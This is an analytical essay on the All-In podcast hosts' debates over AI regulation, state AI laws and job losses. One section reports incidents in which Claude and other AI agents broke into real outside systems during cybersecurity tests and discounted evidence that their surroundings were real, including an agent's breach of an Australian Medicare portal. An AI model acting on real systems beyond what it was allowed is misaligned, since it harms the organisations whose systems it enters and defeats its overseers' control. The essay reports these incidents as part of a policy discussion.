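Sacks meant the membership rule to prevent capture, and Calacanis agreed that "the fix can't be in". Sacks suggested Jensen Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and perhaps Mira Murati, who had just launched a platform for open models. Only Murati runs anything like a startup. Nvidia, Meta and Musk's companies have different interests from Anthropic's, so they might stop Anthropic from writing the rules for its own benefit, but they would have less reason to protect a company with ten employees.

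Calacanis suggested testing the top ten or twenty performers on a benchmark. Sacks wanted to test only models that improve on the best existing one, reasoning that other models add no new danger. If the best model scored 80 on some test and a new one scored 79, Calacanis's rule would probably cover the new model and Sacks's would exempt it. Sacks's reasoning works when both models are closed. But if the new model is open, anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards, so it could be more dangerous than the better model that its developer still controls. Calacanis's rule handles this case better, though he may only have been asking Sacks to be specific, as a moderator would.

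Palihapitiya thought the plan would stop a handful of rich companies from shutting out later competitors, and said "we should just get on with it". All four hosts were broadly in favour, which is unusual for them on this subject. Their remaining disagreements were small. Friedberg, for instance, had listed "social manipulation" among the risks to test for, which sounds close to what Sacks wanted to leave out.

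Sacks had a larger worry: he suspected that Anthropic would treat the new body as an "opening bid" and then demand the "FAA for AI" that Amodei had called for. He said the FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft design, and took about five for the Boeing 737 MAX. No AI company could work at that speed. But the 737 MAX is an awkward example for anyone who wants companies to certify their own products, because Boeing's own employees helped to certify it.

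### The "Trojan horse"

Five weeks later, Sacks had turned against the idea. By then, according to Klonick and colleagues, the White House was reportedly reviewing a FINRA-style regulator, and Amodei was publicly defending his views on regulation. On the 21 August show, Sacks called the plan a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports, and warned that a voluntary body could eventually become mandatory.

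In July he had accepted that, provided the body proved itself first. He had already said he distrusted Anthropic's support, so his change of mind is less abrupt than it looks. He seems to have become less confident that anyone would keep to his conditions. He now described FINRA itself as a body that protects big banks from startups, which would have been a good reason to reject it as a model in July.

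In his most specific argument, he predicted that regulators would ban open models in the name of fairness, by holding every model to safety standards that open models can't meet by design, Shortform reports. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a faulty model would sound neutral but effectively ban open models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Palihapitiya argued that open models are easier to check because outsiders can follow their reasoning. He too had become less enthusiastic since July, and warned that too many restrictions could make investment in the US "go off of a cliff".

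Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That's true of aviation, for example, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about speed, since an aircraft design can sell for decades while AI companies release new models every few months.

How Calacanis answered the "Trojan horse" charge is less clear. According to Summify's summary of the 21 August 2026 episode, the discussion included an alternative modelled on the film industry, in which AI companies would regulate themselves without reporting to the government. This closely resembles Calacanis's own proposal, and he is the host who had been making the film comparison since 2023. But the summary doesn't attribute the suggestion to him, and it also links the idea to Musk. If Calacanis made the suggestion, he had returned to his original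 proposal and dropped the federal oversight he had seemed happy with in July.

Sacks wanted companies to coordinate on safety in the open, by publishing papers, holding conferences and setting common standards, with existing liability law to punish carelessness. In September he told CBS News that safety was up to the developers. He again relied on liability, and on companies slowing down voluntarily if they thought it necessary. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to the ones that don't. Hassabis's standards body could address this by coordinating a slowdown across the industry.

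### Agents that broke out during testing

Some tests of AI models went wrong while the hosts were arguing about who should run them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September.

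Supporters of self-certification can point out that Anthropic investigated its own models and published an unflattering result. A company that meant to cheat on its tests would be unlikely to publish such a result. The Medicare case is less reassuring, because Australian officials didn't find out for about three months, and Calacanis's scheme would not have required OpenAI to tell them sooner.

The break-ins during tests raise a problem for every plan the hosts discussed. Calacanis, Hassabis and Sacks all put the safeguard at the point of release, but these models did their damage before anyone could have issued a certificate. Calacanis would also leave testing to companies that had failed to seal off their own test environments. The incidents are a strong reason for someone to check how the companies run their tests, though they don't prove that someone else should run them, since an outside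 laboratory could make the same mistake.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December the White House followed the accord with deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards are.

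The accord is voluntary, as Calacanis and Sacks both wanted, but it goes beyond pure self-certification by using outside auditors. If the auditors can only report on a company's procedures, a developer could still release a model that worried them. It isn't clear where Calacanis stands on the accord, or whether the break-ins changed his mind about letting companies certify themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies he wanted to agree on the tests, are not among the six, nor is any early-stage startup of the kind he invests in.

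## State AI laws and job losses

While the White House relied on voluntary commitments, several states passed laws that the largest AI developers have to obey. California tried first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. In its final form, the bill would have required developers to:

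1. write a safety plan and publish a version of it;
2. build in a way to shut the model down;
3. hire an outside auditor every year;
4. report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could sue a developer who broke the rules, but no official had to approve a model before its release.

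Many investors strongly opposed SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) described an earlier draft as making developers liable for what other people did with their models, even if those people had modified them. Developers who feared such lawsuits might stop publishing open models, which would affect startups that build on them. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that companies were wrong to think existing law exempted software. If he was right, the bill added less liability than its opponents feared.

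Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection should worry anyone who opposed the bill on behalf of startups, since a law that met it would have covered many more small companies.

It's unclear what Calacanis thought of SB 1047 at the time, or whether he agreed with Sacks, who called it "incredibly obtrusive". A year later Calacanis told his listeners that the bill would have required "extensive safety tests" and that the industry had pushed back, but those remarks don't show whether he supported it.

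### One rulebook or fifty

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

The hosts discussed SB 53 days later. Calacanis introduced the law and got it partly wrong. He thought it was still going through the legislature, and he compared it to Apple's App Store, where Apple can refuse to carry an app. "You gotta go to the government to release a new model," he said. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report and release the model without anyone's permission. Sacks described the law more accurately and said that on its own it would be red tape but "wouldn't be so bad".

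Sacks worried about what would happen if every state did the same. He said legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and states had enacted 118 AI laws. A company might have to report the same incident to fifty agencies with different definitions and deadlines, which he called "a trap for startups". He also expected California to go further, because Wiener and his allies had 17 more bills.

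Suppose each state's paperwork costs a company $1 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6 percent of its revenue to comply in three states, but 10 percent to comply in fifty. Sacks's objection would therefore become serious if most states wrote their own versions. But if the other states copied California's revenue threshold, few startups would face these costs, and almost none of the companies Calacanis invests in would be near the threshold.

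The objection is stronger against Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", which also covers businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. Sacks gave the example of a mortgage lender whose software looks only at credit ratings and savings. If it still turned down more applicants from one racial group, he said, the state could prosecute both the lender and the developer. The only way he could see for developers to comply was to build a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models and so make them less truthful. That doesn't quite follow, because the law asked developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, and they could do much of that by testing their models and warning customers about the models' limits. Still, a company afraid of being sued might change its model's answers to be safe.

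Palihapitiya wanted a complete moratorium on state rules until the federal government had written its own. Friedberg also wanted Congress to override the states. He complained that state laws let officials inspect AI systems when they should only punish people who caused harm.

That left Calacanis to make the case for the states, at first as a "steel man". He said states already set their own policies on taxes, education, alcohol and abortion, and asked why they shouldn't have a say on AI. Speaking for himself, he said, "I'm torn on this one." He had moved to Texas partly for freedoms that other states didn't offer, and he liked that people could choose where to live based on the laws they wanted. He also thought that presidents from Obama to Trump had gathered too much power. But he disliked how the AI laws were written, and when Sacks asked whether he liked Colorado's, he said, "No. Of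 course not."

They argued longest over California's car emission standards, which Palihapitiya had used as a warning about what happens when one state sets its own rules. Calacanis said he had supported the standards because they had cleared most of the smog that was shortening Californians' lives. Sacks replied that California's market is so large that its rules apply everywhere, since carmakers can't build a different model for each state. Calacanis pointed out that carmakers had done so.

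Sacks has the stronger argument on AI. Anthropic couldn't limit Fable to users in the United States when the government restricted it in 2026, so a separate version for Colorado might be hard to manage. But his argument doesn't show that California's standard is bad. If a state's rule prevents a real harm, other states may benefit when companies apply it nationally.

Calacanis ended by asking for one example of harm from AI that existing law didn't cover. Nobody on the show had one, so he concluded that the states were overreaching and asked listeners to email him. But the purpose of a reporting law like SB 53 is to make sure officials learn of incidents, including those that are already illegal. Hacking a government website is a crime almost everywhere, but Australian officials would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner if there had been a duty to report it.

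The subject came up again on 7 November 2025, with the investor Brad Gerstner as guest, in a chapter that All-In (2025) labelled "the need for a federal framework on AI". Cockatoo's transcript has no speaker labels, but the person leading the discussion is almost certainly Calacanis, because he addresses Palihapitiya and Sacks by name and repeats the point about smog. This time he said he wasn't "for or against" state regulation, and asked Sacks whether he had heard any good defence of it. Shortform's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* (2025) seems to put Calacanis among the supporters of a national policy, but the transcript doesn't support that, at least in the exchange about overriding the states.

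Sacks conceded more than he had in October. He said there were "definitely areas where you don't preempt" and that people could argue the constitutional question either way. His main argument was now openly partisan. A quarter of the state bills were in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and he wanted Trump to write the rules instead of those states' Democratic governors. That should persuade Republicans only while they hold the White House. A later Democratic president could rewrite a federal rulebook, and Texas couldn't opt out. Calacanis's worry about presidential power applies here, though he didn't bring it up.

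### Washington against the states

Sacks's side had already lost once in Congress, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Sacks blamed Republican anger at big technology companies, which many conservatives accuse of censoring them.

Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The White House also pressured Republican states, although Sacks had presented state regulation as mainly a problem of Democratic ones. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in March that Republican legislators in several states, worried about children, jobs and privacy, wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House.

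Later that month the administration sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and Other Developments* (2026) describes proposals for sector-by-sector national standards that would override state AI laws. The proposals have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept passing their own laws in the meantime.

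Anthropic partly sided with the states but also wanted a national law. It backed SB 53 and was the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with it, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). The company said the law would stop developers from quietly dropping their safety commitments later. In June 2026, it asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

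Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also donated to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, an opposing political committee, planned to spend $125 million.

According to Video Highlight's summary of the July 2026 show, the hosts discussed Anthropic's plan, reported by Politico, to tighten AI rules state by state. They returned to the charge of regulatory capture, but it doesn't fit the laws Anthropic supported very well, because SB 53 puts its main costs on Anthropic and a handful of its largest rivals. The charge would fit better if later laws lowered the threshold. Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, says OpenAI was also lobbying for state laws, though of the opposite kind, and concludes that companies should treat the patchwork of state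 laws as permanent.

New York and Illinois have since added to it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

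Sacks was right that the deadlines would differ. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California and three to New York. But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting every incident within three days. So far the laws are more alike than he predicted, and audits are the main new cost.

Calacanis gave his clearest statement on state power in June 2026, when discussing data centres. "My politics are very much in favor of state rights and local rights," he told Tim Miller of The Bulwark, a political news site, in *The Real Reason Silicon Valley Won't Criticize Trump* (2026). He said people in Maine could ban data centres if they didn't want them, and Texas would take the business. He compared this to a company testing two versions of a product.

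A month later New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Calacanis's reasoning implies that it was entitled to do so. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI models because, unlike a data centre, a model is on sale in every state. In July one of the hosts mentioned self-driving cars, another technology that states regulate separately. But Video Highlight doesn't name the speaker and presents the cars only as something to monitor, so the remark isn't good evidence that Calacanis expected or wanted states to decide about AI.

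### Whether AI is taking jobs

On the November 2025 show, Gerstner said states were also resisting because "doomers" had frightened people about their jobs and Republican governors were responding to their voters. Sacks blamed three left-leaning technology billionaires, who he said had put more than a billion dollars into groups that spread such fears. The origins of SB 1047 were apparently less organised. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of the bill's history to a woman who hadn't known that states had senators, and who worked out her pitch in the car before explaining AI risk to a state senator.

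Gerstner and Sacks both thought the fear of job losses was unfounded. Calacanis didn't, and it led to one of his sharpest quarrels with Sacks. He had several pieces of evidence:

1. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had reached 9.2 percent.
2. Startups he worked with were using AI for tasks they would once have trained a young employee to do.
3. Leaked Amazon documents described plans to avoid hiring 600,000 people by automating its warehouses.
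4. Layoffs were the highest since 2003.

He overstated the last of these. He first called it the highest quarterly total in over twenty years, but the chart he later showed compared only Octobers. The 2008 and 2020 recessions brought far more layoffs.

Sacks had already rejected the gloomier forecasts in August 2025, as Lichtenberg reported in Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. He answered with a chart showing that white-collar jobs had stayed at a steady share of US employment. He thought that share would have fallen if AI were replacing office workers. Calacanis noticed that the chart stopped in early 2025. Sacks also said that young graduates might be struggling because they had chosen degrees with little economic value, and that "the plural of anecdotes is not data".

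They were partly arguing about different jobs at Amazon. The company was also cutting about 30,000 office jobs, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said AI wasn't the reason. Calacanis accepted that, but he was talking about warehouse jobs that Amazon would never create. Sacks replied that Amazon had bought a robotics company a decade earlier and was following a long-standing plan, and he accused Calacanis of switching between the present and the future to win the argument. Calacanis said Sacks and Palihapitiya were "captured" and no longer objective.

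Jobs that a company never creates are hard to find in the statistics, because nobody is laid off. Their absence would show up later as slower hiring, mostly of people looking for their first job. So it was sensible for Calacanis to look at youth unemployment, but we can't tell the cause from that figure. Young people's unemployment is normally about twice the national rate, and it was higher than 9.2 percent for years after the 2008 crisis, long before ChatGPT.

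Calacanis had said, "We'll see who's right in the coming months." There was no sign of a collapse by 29 May 2026, when the hosts held "The Great AI Jobs Debate" (All-In, 2026). Shortform's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God* (2026) reports that Sacks cited unemployment of 4.3 percent and a 15 percent rise in job postings for software engineers over the year. If AI were destroying jobs, he could reasonably expect programming jobs to go first, because programming is the work AI does best. Calacanis pointed to Mark Zuckerberg, who had named AI as a reason for job cuts at Meta. Sacks called such explanations "AI washing", by which he meant that companies had hired too many people after the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse.

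Sacks's figures count against a general jobs crisis, but they can't rule out the narrower problem Calacanis described. People aged 20 to 24 make up roughly 9 percent of the US labour force. If AI raised their unemployment rate by two points and affected nobody else, the national rate would rise by less than 0.2 points, which is easy to miss. The rise in software postings also followed a long slump, and it doesn't show how many jobs were open to beginners.

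Calacanis himself said in May that some 25 to 35 million American jobs turn over every year, which makes the possible losses from AI look small. But most of that turnover is people moving between similar jobs. A truck driver who leaves one haulage company can usually join another, but not if every company has switched to self-driving trucks.

### The Bulwark interview and Calacanis's remedies

In the June interview Calacanis was gloomier about particular jobs. He expected AI to replace truck drivers, factory workers, people who assemble bowls of food, and middle managers, whose work he described as setting up meetings and keeping people on track. He had earlier predicted that within three to five years it would seem absurd for a human to touch an Amazon package before it reached the customer. He also worried about graduates with $150,000 or more of debt. He said Shopify's managers had to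 show that AI couldn't do a job before they hired anyone, a policy he considered logical for the company but "devastating" for people starting out.

Calacanis's best evidence came from his own work as an investor. For ten years, founders had been asking him to fund products that would let restaurants get rid of cashiers or the person making the fries, and he said nothing appealed more to the executives who run a company's operations. This shows what companies want to buy, but a founder's pitch is a poor guide to how well the product works. He also partly supported Sacks's side by saying that technology companies had "always bloated" their staff, sometimes to keep talented people away from competitors. If so, some of the cuts would have come without AI.

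Calacanis thought some people in technology denied the job losses to protect Trump, who had supported AI "relentlessly". He predicted chaos in the short term but not permanent mass unemployment. He said anyone who knew how to use AI would find work, and added, "long term I think we'll be okay".

The interview's published summary credits him with two proposals. He wanted to raise the minimum wage by a dollar a year for seven years, to $15, and he wanted universal health care. He offered them as ways to counter socialist movements, so they weren't specifically a response to AI. (The federal minimum is $7.25, so seven one-dollar rises would actually stop at $14.25.)

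A higher minimum wage could even speed up automation. Suppose a machine that assembles bowls costs a restaurant $12 for every hour of work it replaces. The restaurant would keep its employee at $7.25 an hour, but at $15 it would save money by buying the machine. The policy would help only people who still had low-paid jobs.

Universal health care fits the problem better, because most working-age Americans get their insurance through an employer and often lose it when they lose their job. It would help whether the job was lost to automation or to the employer's bankruptcy. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards makes a similar case in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She doesn't expect AI to leave a class of Americans permanently out of work, but she still wants the government to repair the safety net.

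Neither of these social policies would regulate AI. Employers and taxpayers would pay for them, and developers wouldn't have to test a model, report an accident or ask anyone's permission. Calacanis could therefore worry much more than Sacks about jobs while wanting similarly light rules for AI companies.

Public ownership of AI companies would come closer to regulation. On the November show one host, probably Palihapitiya, said he'd be glad for taxpayers to own a piece of OpenAI. In June 2026 Sacks called Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for government stakes in AI companies a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, Fortune reported, while Trump was considering public stakes himself. Such stakes could spread the profits from automation to people who had lost work to it, but they would also give the government a financial reason to protect companies it partly owned from new competitors.
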